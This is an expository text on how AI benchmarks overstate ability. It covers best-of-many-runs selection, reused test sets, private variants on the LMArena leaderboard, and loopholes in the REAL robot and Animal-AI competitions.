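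In each of these repairs, the researchers already knew which two features had coincided in training. Builders of a new system seldom know this. The Pong shortcut went unnoticed for years, even though Pong is one of the most studied games in the field. Training on a very wide range of games, as in DeepMind's XLand, is appealing partly because builders who can't guess what to vary can try to vary almost everything.

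## Reporting the best of many runs

The Pong agent learned its shortcut in training, but developers can also overfit by trying different settings and random seeds (which fix the chance events in a run) and publishing the highest score. Suppose a team runs the same program twenty times, and every run produces a robot with a true success rate of 60 per cent. Each robot gets a limited number of trials, so the measured rates vary around 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the best of the twenty will score about 65.6 per cent, even though all twenty robots are equally able.

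If n scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest score is

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] = μ + σ · m(n), where m(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x. Any of the n draws could be the highest, and if it lands at x, the other n − 1 must all land lower. The integral covers every possible x and gives 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. The best of twenty runs therefore scores 60 + 3 × 1.87 = 65.6, and eighty more runs would add less than two points.

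In practice, some versions are better than others. If real differences account for half the variance in the scores and measurement error for the other half, the best score is still about 65.6, but the winner's true success rate is about 62.8 on average. Choosing the winner gains the team 2.8 points of ability, and its score overstates its true success rate by another 2.8. Much of the dispute over selection is about how much of the variance comes from real differences.

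### Weng's charge of misconduct

Juyang Weng, one of the founders of developmental AI, calls this practice post-selection. In *On "Deep Learning" Misconduct*, Weng (2022) compares developers who do this to a lottery winner who credits the prize to a technique and never mentions the losing tickets. Weng objects that they hide the results of their worse networks. Weng also objects that they report a score as a test result when they used the same data to pick the best network, which makes that choice part of training. Weng calls both misconduct but does not claim that anyone intended to deceive.

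Weng illustrates the extreme case of post-selection with a program that learns nothing. It stores its training examples, guesses a label at random for every test image, and starts again with a new seed until all the guesses are right. The program achieves zero error if developers can make unlimited attempts and report only the last. The proof is sound, but it assumes unlimited time. With 10,000 test images in ten classes, the program would need about 10 to the power of 10,000 attempts, so the proof is little help in estimating how much a real laboratory gains from a few dozen.

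Weng (2024) argues in *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning* that developers should publish the average error of all the networks they trained, and preferably also the best, worst, median and quartile errors. This includes networks tuned by hand as well as those that differ only in their seeds. For the twenty identical robots, readers would see an average success rate of 60 per cent and a range from roughly 54 to 66. Weng contrasts this with developmental networks, where developers grow a single network for a whole life and count every error it makes.

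The usual safeguard is to divide the data into three parts. Developers train systems on the first part, choose among them using the second, called the validation set, and test the chosen one on the third. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, advises keeping the third part in a "vault" until the end. Weng argues that a validation set does not justify post-selection. His "Lost Luck theorem" states that the network with the best validation score has the same expected error on a future test as any other, so the average error across all the networks is the best forecast.

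The proof assumes that, without further information, all the networks are equally good in expectation. That assumption is true of the twenty identical robots, whose winner would fall back to 60 on a new test. It is false when some settings work better than others, and the validation scores are evidence about which ones do. A search on a validation set can still end on a system worse than one it had found earlier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined a large collection of searches and found that this did not happen in about 60 per cent of them.

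Even where the theorem holds, a third, unused data set gives an accurate score, because the lucky robot would score about 60 on it and the team would report that. The charge of testing on training data therefore doesn't apply to developers who kept such a set apart. Weng replies that authors usually have the test set, and that an independent agency should hold it. That is a good reason for outside testing, but having the test set doesn't by itself show that anyone misused it.

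The complaint about hidden results is harder to dismiss, because even a clean test of the best run doesn't show how well the method usually works. If one training run in twenty produces a good robot, a buyer can be happy with that robot, but someone who copies the method probably won't get a good one. Researchers in developmental AI make claims about methods, and the average over all runs is the right figure for such claims. Weng's rule is therefore a good one whether or not the misconduct charge is fair.

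*Why Deep Learning's Performance Data Are Misleading* (Weng, 2022) does not cover how often developers use their test data to choose among models. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives some evidence that the practice is common. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, checks a network after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that did best on the images used for the final score.

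### A decade on the same test images

Repeated use of one test set could do more damage than the formula suggests. The formula applies when a team prepares all its systems before testing any of them. As *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains, researchers usually see how earlier models scored before they design the next one, so the test results can influence the design. Thousands of papers had used the same few test sets in this way, and many researchers suspected that a good part of the reported progress was not real.

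In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that had been in heavy use for almost ten years. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and labelling instructions. Across a wide range of existing models, accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

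Those falls look like overfitting, but the pattern across models points elsewhere. Later models had more years of tuning on the old images behind them, so they should have lost the most. Instead the order of the models barely changed, and the relation between old and new accuracy was close to a straight line:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

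Both slopes are above 1. A slope below 1 would mean that gains on the old images were partly lost on the new ones. The slope for CIFAR-10 is steep partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. The best model's accuracy fell only from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, but its error rate nearly tripled, while the error rate of the weakest model listed did not quite double. The stable order of the models is stronger evidence than the slopes.

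Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They had asked paid workers whether each candidate picture showed the object named, and recorded how many agreed. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when they matched the new ImageNet set to the original's rate of agreement, but rose by 2.1 when they used the pictures with the highest agreement. All these pictures had correct labels, so a seemingly minor choice about which ones to include changed the score by about 14 points. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that every model's score was inflated by roughly the same amount, because the new images did not come from exactly the same distribution as the old.

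Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, offers a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout, and a private part that decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 contests. In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points in either direction and centred on zero, even though the busiest contest had 35,247 submissions. Among the top tenth of entries, the public score was sometimes too high, but only by about one point in the largest contests.

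Five of the 34 contests had bigger gaps. One had not split its data at random, and the other four had very little test data. Of those four, one used recordings from seven people, and the other three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

To measure the effect of selection, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five data sets and compared choosing among 30 random settings by validation score with choosing by test score. Choosing by test score added 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with only 2,767 examples in all. When every kind of model got this advantage, the rankings hardly changed, with one pair of neighbours swapping places on each of two data sets. But when one model got it and its rivals did not,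 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. Trying random settings is a mild form of search, so a developer who learns from each score might gain more.

These findings show that years of competition did not fit image classifiers closely to particular photographs, which supports the ranking of classifiers. But the findings concern new examples of a familiar task, which are the least demanding kind of held-out test.

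### Twenty-seven private variants

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, concerns unequal chances to select the best result. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry method, in which the gap between two models' ratings determines how often one should beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 50-point lead is expected to win about 57 per cent of the time.

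Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site.

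Singh and colleagues also tried the practice. Two identical copies of one Cohere model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They recommended that the site publish every score permanently and cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company at a time.

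LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It states that any developer may test private variants and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It also objects that the researchers' simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrarily chosen spread. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

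The expected-maximum formula explains most of the difference between these figures. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies about 5. The 11-point figure comes from LMArena's simulation of identical copies, so it measures luck alone. A standard deviation of 27 points makes sense only if the variants really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena's operators, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants and argues that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

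LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. A better defence is that votes keep arriving after a model's release and gradually reduce the effect of luck on its score. Under LMArena's May 2025 policy, if a company tested more than ten models in parallel, a score is "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. If the site keeps 3,000 earlier votes in the average, three-fifths of the effect of luck will remain at that point. The policy still lets companies see private scores and withdraw variants.

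Collecting new votes can't correct for a variant that is really better at pleasing Arena voters but no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues report a related effect from training. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

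Private variants of one model also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so luck adds less to the best score among them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. They also found that in 391 of 394 pairs of neighbours on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically reliable, even assuming no one had picked the best of several variants.

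### Few tasks, noisy scores, many attempts

The size of a test largely determines how much luck can raise the best score. If a system has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding on each of N independent tasks, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / N). The table combines this with the expected-maximum formula to show how many percentage points above 60 the best score is expected to be when all the systems are equally good and their errors are unrelated.

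| Tasks in the test | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

ImageNet and the large Kaggle contests belong in the bottom row or below it, which helps to explain why reusing their test sets so often did little harm. Robot experiments and many agent benchmarks belong nearer the top, because physical trials take time and someone has to write each benchmark task. A team that tries twenty versions on a hundred tasks can report a nine-point improvement that is due only to chance.

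Graders can also add noise. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied the same formula to 4,676 Arena matches judged by language models. Picking the best of 27 variants added 32 to 56 rating points, depending on how the evaluators set up the scoring. Averaging over more judges and wordings cut the possible gain by about 43 per cent.

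The easiest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks and report only the second score. Organisers can enforce this by keeping the final tasks hidden, as the organisers of the ARC puzzles do. To support a claim about a learning method, the team would have to retest all twenty robots, or at least a random few, because the winner's second score would be a poor predictor of the next run's result.

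## The REAL robot competition: goals revealed only after learning

Testing on new tasks can expose a robot that won by luck, but a robot trained on tasks of the same kind may still be able to do little else. In the REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) competition, a robot first plays with some objects and is given tasks involving them only after it has finished learning. Researchers in the European project GOAL-Robots launched the competition in 2019, with aims very close to those of developmental AI. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) compares the two phases to a human childhood guided mainly by curiosity and an adulthood guided mainly by outside needs.

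### Twenty hours of play, then fifty pictures

The robot is a simulated arm with seven joints and a gripper. It stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. A camera views the scene from above, and the robot can also sense its joint angles and any contact inside the gripper.

Under the 2020 rules in AIcrowd's *Welcome to REAL Robots 2020!*, the robot can play for 15 million time steps. Each step simulates 5 milliseconds, so this "intrinsic phase" lasts about 20.8 simulated hours. The robot receives no reward or goal during this phase. Nobody resets the table, although the simulator puts back any object that falls off.

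The "extrinsic phase" then tests the robot on 50 goals, with 10,000 steps (50 simulated seconds) for each. The simulator puts the objects in new places and shows the robot a picture of how the table should look. In 25 of the goals, everything stays on the table top. Another 15 also involve the shelf, and in the last 10 the objects can be anywhere and at any angle.

When the time is up, the grader measures the distance d between each object and its target:

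score = exp(−c × d), with c set so that a distance of 10 cm earns 0.25

This makes c equal to ln 4 / 10, or about 0.139 per centimetre, so an object's score halves with every 5 cm of distance from its target. An object exactly on target scores 1, and one 20 cm away scores about 0.06. The grader adds the objects' scores, so the maximum for a goal is 1 with one object and 3 with three. The final score is the average over the 50 goals.

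Because the score falls so steeply with distance, a robot that is sometimes exact can average higher than one that is always roughly right. A robot that puts the cube on target in half of its trials and leaves it 30 cm away in the rest scores about 0.51. One that always leaves it 15 cm away scores 0.125, although the average distance is the same.

### A robot that touches nothing

The score depends on where the objects are, not on whether the robot moved them. If the cube starts 10 cm from its target, a robot that never moves earns 0.25. A robot that pushes the cube in a random direction will probably earn less.

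This decided the first round of the 2019 competition, in which every goal involved three objects. According to AIcrowd's *Round 1 Completed*, controllers that stood still got the best score, 0.235. Random movement scored about 0.100. After the deadline, one team scored 0.134 with a real attempt at the problem, which was better than random movement but well below standing still.

The standstill also shows up in the entries listed in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019*, named after the machine-learning conference that hosted the contest. Two teams had entries with identical scores for every kind of goal: 0.352 on the table top, 0.330 with the shelf and 0.021 with objects at any angle. These scores would be very unlikely to match to three decimal places if both robots had moved the objects.

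A robot that stands still would also score about 0.235 on new goals if the organisers drew them in the same way, so its generalisation gap would be zero and the new goals would not expose it. A better check is to subtract the score for doing nothing, much as Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play in Atari games. The top entry on the 2019 leaderboard scored 0.242, which leaves 0.007. The organisers did use standing still as a baseline, and promised to present a winning method at the conference only if it scored higher.

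In *REAL-2019*, Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues (2020) report that the contest had 75 subscribers and six finalists. They describe it as very hard and note that it combined problems researchers usually tackle separately, such as exploring without reward, learning to recognise objects, and learning new skills without losing old ones.

### The loophole the organisers foresaw

Even if the goals are hidden from the robot while it learns, a designer who knows them may be able to train it for them. The rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* warn that it would be "easy" for someone who knew the environment and the final tasks to write a reward that taught the robot to grasp and move objects.

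Suppose an engineer gives the robot a small reward for touching the cube and a larger one for sliding it to places the cube hasn't been. The engineer could call this curiosity, but the robot would spend its 20 hours practising almost exactly what the test will measure. Every goal picture in the test is new to the robot, but its designer expected similar ones, so the score is weak evidence of what Chollet called developer-aware generalisation. The organisers used three defences against this.

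The competition's Golden Rule forbids entrants from using the test's scoring function, or any variant of it, as a reward to train the robot. This applied even in the lenient first round of 2019, when entrants could use ready-made programs to recognise the objects. The rule does not stop a person from looking at the score. AIcrowd describes a script in the 2020 starter kit that ran both phases on the entrant's own computer and could show the scores on video. A team could try ten kinds of curiosity at home and submit whichever scored best, without ever giving the robot the scoring function as a reward.

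**Running both phases on the organisers' machines.** In the first round of 2019, entrants trained their robots at home and the organisers ran only the test. A robot could therefore have had far more practice than the organisers intended, or the wrong kind. In the second round the organisers ran the learning phase too, which prevented both. But the learning phase was slow to run. It was 10 million steps that year, which took two days and eight hours even for an agent that did nothing, according to AIcrowd's *intrinsic phase timeout*. In 2020 the organisers planned to run the learning phase only for the ten finalists.

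This defence enforces the "closed skull" of autonomous mental development, which bars people from directly changing the robot's internal representations, but only once the robot is switched on. The robot still starts with whatever the designer wrote into its program.

Entrants had to open their source code to the organisers, who said they would check samples during the contest and every final entry. An inspector can find a line that rewards the gripper for approaching the cube, but it is harder to decide which other design choices give the robot information about the task. Entrants repeatedly asked about this, and the organisers answered some questions in AIcrowd's *Cropping images rule exception and other rules clarifications* and others in AIcrowd's forum for the 2019 contest.

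| Designer's choice | Ruling | Organisers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for bringing the gripper close to the cube | Forbidden | The robot should not know that the cube will matter |
| Program that locates the red cube | Forbidden | It contains knowledge of the task |
| Removing the unchanging background from images | Allowed | It works for any object |
| Compressing images with a general method | Allowed | It would also suit other objects and tasks |
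| Restricting the joints so the arm stays over the table | Forbidden in the final round | It gives away where the useful actions are |
| Cropping the camera image | One fixed crop allowed | Most of the picture is blank |

The rulings depend on whether a choice would also help with other tasks. This is a sensible principle, but choices can meet it to different degrees. The organisers admitted that it is hard to crop the image without using some knowledge of the task, since the obvious choice is to zoom in on the table.

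An inspector also sees only the final choices in the code, and many of these are just numbers. The organisers' example program compresses each picture into seven numbers. Its designers call seven an arbitrary choice and remark that two would probably be enough for someone who knew the task, because a cube on a table has only two coordinates. A team could have used that knowledge to pick two, and an inspector could not have told from the code why it did.

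### REAL-X and the ready-made push

The example program comes from Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *An open-ended learning architecture to face the REAL 2020 simulated robot competition*. It works like this:

1. During play, the robot makes a random movement and returns its arm to a "home" position, out of the camera's way. It stores the picture from before the movement, the movement itself, and the picture from after.
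2. The program removes the background from all the pictures and trains a neural network to compress each one into seven numbers.
3. In the test, the program compresses the goal picture too. It then searches for a chain of stored movements that leads from the present state to the goal, treating two states as the same if their numbers are close enough.
4. If the search fails, the program loosens its standard of "close enough" and tries again, through as many as 200 levels. If it still has no plan, the robot stays still.

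This is similar to the lookup table in the earlier example of the pushing robot, since it also replays stored movements, but nobody chose the entries with particular targets in mind. The program stores the effect of each movement and can join several movements to put the cube somewhere new.

Cartoni and colleagues developed it into a family of programs called REAL-X and tested them with different amounts of built-in help. With the most help, the robot could use a ready-made push. It chose start and end points on the table, and the software lowered the gripper, slid it from one to the other and raised the arm. Without the push, the robot had to choose a series of joint positions. The scores in the table are for a single cube seen through the camera, so the maximum is 1.

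| How the robot moves | Random movement | REAL-X, random play | REAL-X, play guided by a change predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made push | about 0.02 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Its own joint positions | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

The best score with the push, 0.234, equals that of a robot that always leaves the cube about 10.5 cm from the target. It is almost the same as the 2019 score for standing still, but only by coincidence, because the 2019 goals involved three objects.

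Removing the push cut the best program's score by more than a third, and its lead over random movement by nearly half. The push takes four numbers, two for each end. In the first version of the program, a movement made from joint positions could take up to 70 numbers, for ten positions of seven joints each. Most such movements wave the arm in the air. Whoever wrote the push had already found the small set of movements that slide things across a table, which is a large part of what the robot was supposed to discover.

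The overall scores understate how much the push helped on the table top. The push can't reach the shelf, so nearly all its points come from the 25 table-top goals, where the first version of the program averaged more than 0.4. Even if the best program with joint control had earned all its points on those goals, it would have averaged at most 0.30 on them. Its actual average was lower, because it also earned points on the other 25 goals. It never learned to put an object on the shelf, but some of its flailing movements knocked objects off, and it could use those movements when a goal required it.

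The robot still had some help when it scored 0.149, because its arm returned home after every movement. This gave the camera a clear view and divided the robot's experience into neat units of before and after. The fall from 0.234 to 0.149 therefore measures the effect of removing one piece of built-in knowledge, and removing others would probably lower the score again. Removing help one piece at a time reveals more about where a score comes from than any rule about what entrants may build in.

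Random movement is a weak baseline, as the 2019 round had shown, and Cartoni and colleagues don't compare their programs with a robot that stands still. However, their figures can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on a motionless robot's score. Random pushes hit the cube about one time in six, and a trial has time for ten. If the pushes are independent, the robot misses with all ten in about 16 per cent of trials, and in those it earns exactly what a motionless robot would. Since the random robot averaged only about 0.02 over all trials, a motionless robot could hardly have averaged more than 0.14. Its average would probably be well below that, because the random robot must have earned some of its points in other trials. So the score of 0.234 almost certainly reflects learning. The score of 0.149 probably does too, but running trials with the arm switched off would have settled the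 question.

More objects made the problem much harder. With two objects, REAL-X with random play scored 0.095 out of a possible 2, against 0.060 for random movement. The program compares whole scenes, and with several objects on the table it rarely finds a stored scene with all of them in roughly the right places. Moving one object can also knock another.

Few outsiders produced results that could be compared. The organisers named two eligible entrants with valid submissions in the first round of 2020, which allowed the ready-made push. AIcrowd's *Round 2 starts on November 16th!* announced that the second round would forbid the push and withhold the objects' positions, but would keep most other simplifications, such as letting robots leave the gripper unused. A further edition, described in ICDL's *REAL Competition*, ran from August 2021 to June 2022 with the same two phases. It too gave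 entrants a working program to build on.

### Curiosity in place of a reward

A robot without a goal needs some other reason to do one thing rather than another, and random movement wastes most of its time. Developmental roboticists usually turn to intrinsic motivation, and the organisers expected entrants to use it. One common form rewards the robot for being surprised. At each step:

1. A network predicts what the camera will show after the robot's next movement.
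2. The robot makes the movement, and the program compares the new picture with the prediction.
3. The size of the error becomes the reward, for example r = (predicted − observed)², added up over the picture or a compressed version of it.
4. The network learns from its error, so the same event will be less surprising next time. The policy, meanwhile, shifts towards movements that earned a high reward.

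A robot that swings its arm through empty air soon learns to predict the result, and the reward fades. If the arm then happens to hit the cube, the cube moves in a way the network did not predict and the reward jumps. The robot tries to hit the cube again, and keeps getting rewarded as long as the cube moves in new ways. The organisers accepted this method because it would work with any object. They noted that the first contact has to happen by chance, since a reward that steered the robot straight to the cube would almost certainly contain forbidden information.

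REAL-X's change predictor used a simpler signal. The program learned to predict whether a proposed movement would change anything on the table, and dropped movements predicted to have no effect. By the end of play, about half of the robot's movements hit the cube, compared with one in six under random play. In one run, the robot collected 4,269 movements that shifted the cube by more than a centimetre, compared with 2,435 without the predictor.

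Yet the score rose only from 0.222 to 0.234 with the push, and from 0.139 to 0.149 without it. Cartoni and colleagues found the reason by varying the length of play. With the push, the robot gained most of its score in the first 2,000 of its roughly 15,000 movements, and little after 8,000. It already had plenty of pushes and needed other movements, such as more precise ones or ones that lift the cube onto the shelf. Seeking any change at all does not steer the robot toward those in particular. Cartoni and colleagues still think the predictor would be useful on real robots, where each movement takes time.

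### The noisy television

Rewarding surprise also has a weakness, known as the noisy-television problem. Suppose a television at the end of the table turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the robot watches. The error for the cube might start at 0.4 and fall as the network learns how the cube slides. Once it drops below 0.25, the television gives a larger reward than the cube, and the robot can spend the rest of its 20 hours watching the screen without learning anything.

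REAL has a problem similar to the noisy TV. The organisers noticed that when the arm moves at full speed, tiny differences in its starting position lead to very different collisions. The simulator is deterministic, but a robot that can't measure its position finely enough will never predict the results. If it is rewarded for surprise, it could keep earning reward by slamming into the cube as hard as possible, which is poor practice for placing the cube gently on a target. The organisers considered letting entrants limit the arm's speed for this reason, but not the area it could reach.

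One way round the problem is to reward the robot for reducing its prediction error instead of for being surprised. The error for the television stays at 0.25, so watching it brings no reward. However, the robot has to repeat similar movements many times before it can tell whether its error is falling. Another approach, which Cartoni and colleagues attribute to Pathak and others, trains several networks and rewards the robot when their predictions differ. The predictions differ for a cube whose movements are rare in the training data. For the television, all the networks end up predicting 0.5, so the reward disappears. The change predictor in REAL-X would have no such protection, so with a flickering screen in view, almost any movement would seem to have changed the scene.

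Intrinsic motivation removes the stated goal from the robot's training, but the robot can still overfit to the test through the designer's choice of what to reward. Rewarding surprise, progress, disagreement or change leads to different behaviour. If the designer chooses among them by running the 50-goal test, the test still influences what the robot learns.

### Goals of the robot's own

A curious robot can collect a lot of experience without practising how to achieve a chosen result. Many researchers have therefore used intrinsic motivation to help robots set their own goals. Cartoni and colleagues describe a method by Nair and others (2018) in which the robot gathers pictures of its surroundings, learns to compress them, and picks random points in the compressed space. Each point corresponds to an imagined picture, and the robot trains itself to make the scene match that picture. The pictures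 it collects during training can improve the compression, which gives it new goals to try.

Goals chosen at random tend to resemble the ones the robot has already seen most often. A variant by Pong and others favours rarer pictures. Florensa and others choose goals of intermediate difficulty, which the robot can sometimes reach but not reliably. This keeps practice useful, but the robot has to try each goal several times to find out how hard it is. Someone also has to put everything back at the start of each attempt, which REAL doesn't allow.

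The organisers recommended Nair's method to entrants and confirmed that robots could pick goals from what they had learned. The method is in slight tension with the Golden Rule, because the robot spends its playtime making the table match pictures, which is also what it must do in the test. A designer who knows that the goals will come as pictures has a good reason to choose this method. The organisers' position is defensible, because the robot picks the pictures and would pick others in a different room. But a robot trained this way might do much worse if the goals came in another form, such as a spoken instruction.

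In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) gave a simulated robot, built rather like a truck crane, goals in the form of commands such as "push red pillar left". The commands combine six verbs, six colours and five shapes into 180 possible sentences. The robot trained on 60 of them and encountered the other 120 only in tests. The researchers rewarded it for obeying, for varying its movements and for curiosity, which they measured by how much each observation changed the robot's internal estimate of its situation.

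After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with the full curiosity reward succeeded at 85.1 per cent of the commands they had not practised, against 41 per cent for robots without it. The robots obeyed practised commands long before they could handle the others, so they seem to have memorised first and generalised later. Curiosity mainly saved time, since the robots without it reached 80.8 per cent when Tinker and colleagues trained them for twice as long.

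A simulated tutor set these goals by giving the robot commands and rewards. Whenever a robot achieved any recognised goal, even by accident, the tutor named it. The most curious robots were also curious about the tutor's voice. If the tutor named goals outside the 60 training commands, a robot could have heard some of the test sentences along with the actions they describe, and the most curious robots would have had the most reason to seek out those sentences. Withholding the tutor's comments on the 120 test goals would rule this out.

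The test also reused words the robots knew. A robot that has pushed a red pillar left and a green cone right has practised every part of "push green pillar left", so the result concerns new combinations of familiar tasks. Holding out a verb would be much stricter, but a robot that had never come across "push left" could not know what the words meant. A fair test of a new verb would have to let the robot learn it, and would measure how many attempts that took.

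## The Animal-AI Olympics: hidden tests taken from animal cognition

Entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, held in 2019, knew much less about their tasks than entrants to that year's REAL competition, who knew that their robots would have to match pictures of a table. The organisers of the Olympics adapted experiments that psychologists had used on animals, and hid the resulting tests from both the agents and their developers. McGill, Beyret and Halina (2019) explained in *Challenge Accepted* that entrants, like the animals, would not know the exact tasks in advance. About 60 teams took part over four months.

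### An arena without its tasks

Entrants received a simulated arena, a fenced square 40 times as wide as the agent, and a stock of objects to put in it: walls, transparent barriers, ramps, tunnels, pushable boxes and coloured balls that stand for food. The agent sees the arena from its own position and can move forwards, move backwards or turn. A green ball earns points and ends the test. A yellow ball earns points and lets the test continue, while a red ball or a red patch of floor ends it with a loss. The agent also loses points over time, and it passes if its final total is above a threshold.

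The competition had 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions, for a total of 900 tests. The tasks fell into ten categories of 30, including obstacles, causal reasoning and object permanence (understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight). Entrants could build any practice arenas they liked. According to GoodAI, an AI research company, they saw only the category names and brief descriptions, not the tests themselves.

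They could also submit agents during the contest and see their scores in each category. According to the contest's instructions, published by Animal-AI, this feedback was to use one version of each task, and the final evaluation was to use all three. A team could therefore choose among its agents by their scores on tests very like the final ones. Luck can raise the highest score in a group of agents, as it did for the twenty identical robots.

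Teams could also have guessed what the hidden tests would contain. The organisers had told entrants to expect problems that animals can solve, built only from the objects supplied, and the research on animals is public. A team could have rebuilt the best-known mazes and trained its agent in them. Hiding the tests therefore gave good protection against agents prepared for particular layouts, but less against agents prepared for familiar kinds of problem. The low scores on the harder kinds suggest that such preparation did not help any team much.

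### A detour and a ball that rolls out of sight

In a detour task, the agent has to go round a barrier to reach food, which can mean moving away from the food at first. One version uses a transparent cylinder lying side-on to the agent, with openings at the two ends. The agent can see the food, but the cylinder's wall blocks the direct route. An agent that has only learned to steer towards green will push against the wall until time runs out.

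In one of the object-permanence tests, a green ball starts in the middle of a red patch of floor that the agent can't enter. The lights go out while the ball rolls behind a wall on the left, and the agent has to reach the ball it can no longer see. Chicks a few days old can do something similar. Researchers hide an object the chick has imprinted on and watch where the chick searches. They may use two screens, one too small to hide the object, to see whether the chick searches only where the object could be.

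An agent could find the ball without remembering it, by looking behind every wall. Psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes how these psychologists usually remove cues such as smells, test the same skill with several set-ups, and count only the animal's first encounter with each. The competition follows the same practice with its hidden tasks and multiple versions.

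### How the leading entries did

Denys Makoviichuk built the winning agent, Trrrrr, using PPO, one of the training methods in the Atari experiments. Makoviichuk designed practice arenas by hand, randomised some of their features, and trained the agent in them. Makoviichuk then studied its behaviour on a home-made set of tests and adjusted the arenas, the algorithm or the reward to correct its faults. For example, adding a small reward for upward movement made the agent seek out ramps. Trrrrr was trained for 70 million steps. The runner-up, ironbar, also used PPO, with 20 million steps of training.

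For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that counts food-coloured pixels on the left and right of the image and steers accordingly. The table shows the percentage of tests passed. The middle column averages the entries that beat this program overall. The best scores in different rows may come from different entries.

| Kind of test | Hand-written program | Average entry | Best entry |
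|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between visible foods in a Y-shaped maze | 73 | 76 | 88 |
| Maze with several arms | 7 | 31 | 52 |
| Detours, including cylinders | 0 | 18 | 31 |
| Food that moves out of sight | 0 | 8 | 26 |
| Food affected by gravity or resting on objects | 41 | 31 | 44 |
| Choice of the larger number of foods | 41 | 41 | 50 |
| Familiar tests with altered colours or other surprises | 27 | 35 | 54 |
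| Using objects as tools | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The leading agents got their good averages mostly from tests of simple navigation and choice. According to the organisers' results page, Animal-AI Olympics, three entries passed all nine tests in a T-shaped maze, but no entry passed more than 23 of the 90 object-permanence tests.

In the gravity tests, the average entry did worse than the hand-written program. Crosby and colleagues found that many agents ignored food in the upper half of their view, presumably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about whether they could predict where a falling ball would land.

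The scores for choosing the larger number mislead in the opposite direction. The hand-written program can't count, but it often picks the correct side by adding up pixels, because a larger number of balls usually fills more of the image. In tests with two compartments, an agent choosing at random would also be right half the time. The best score of 50 per cent is therefore very weak evidence of counting.

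### Children in the same arena

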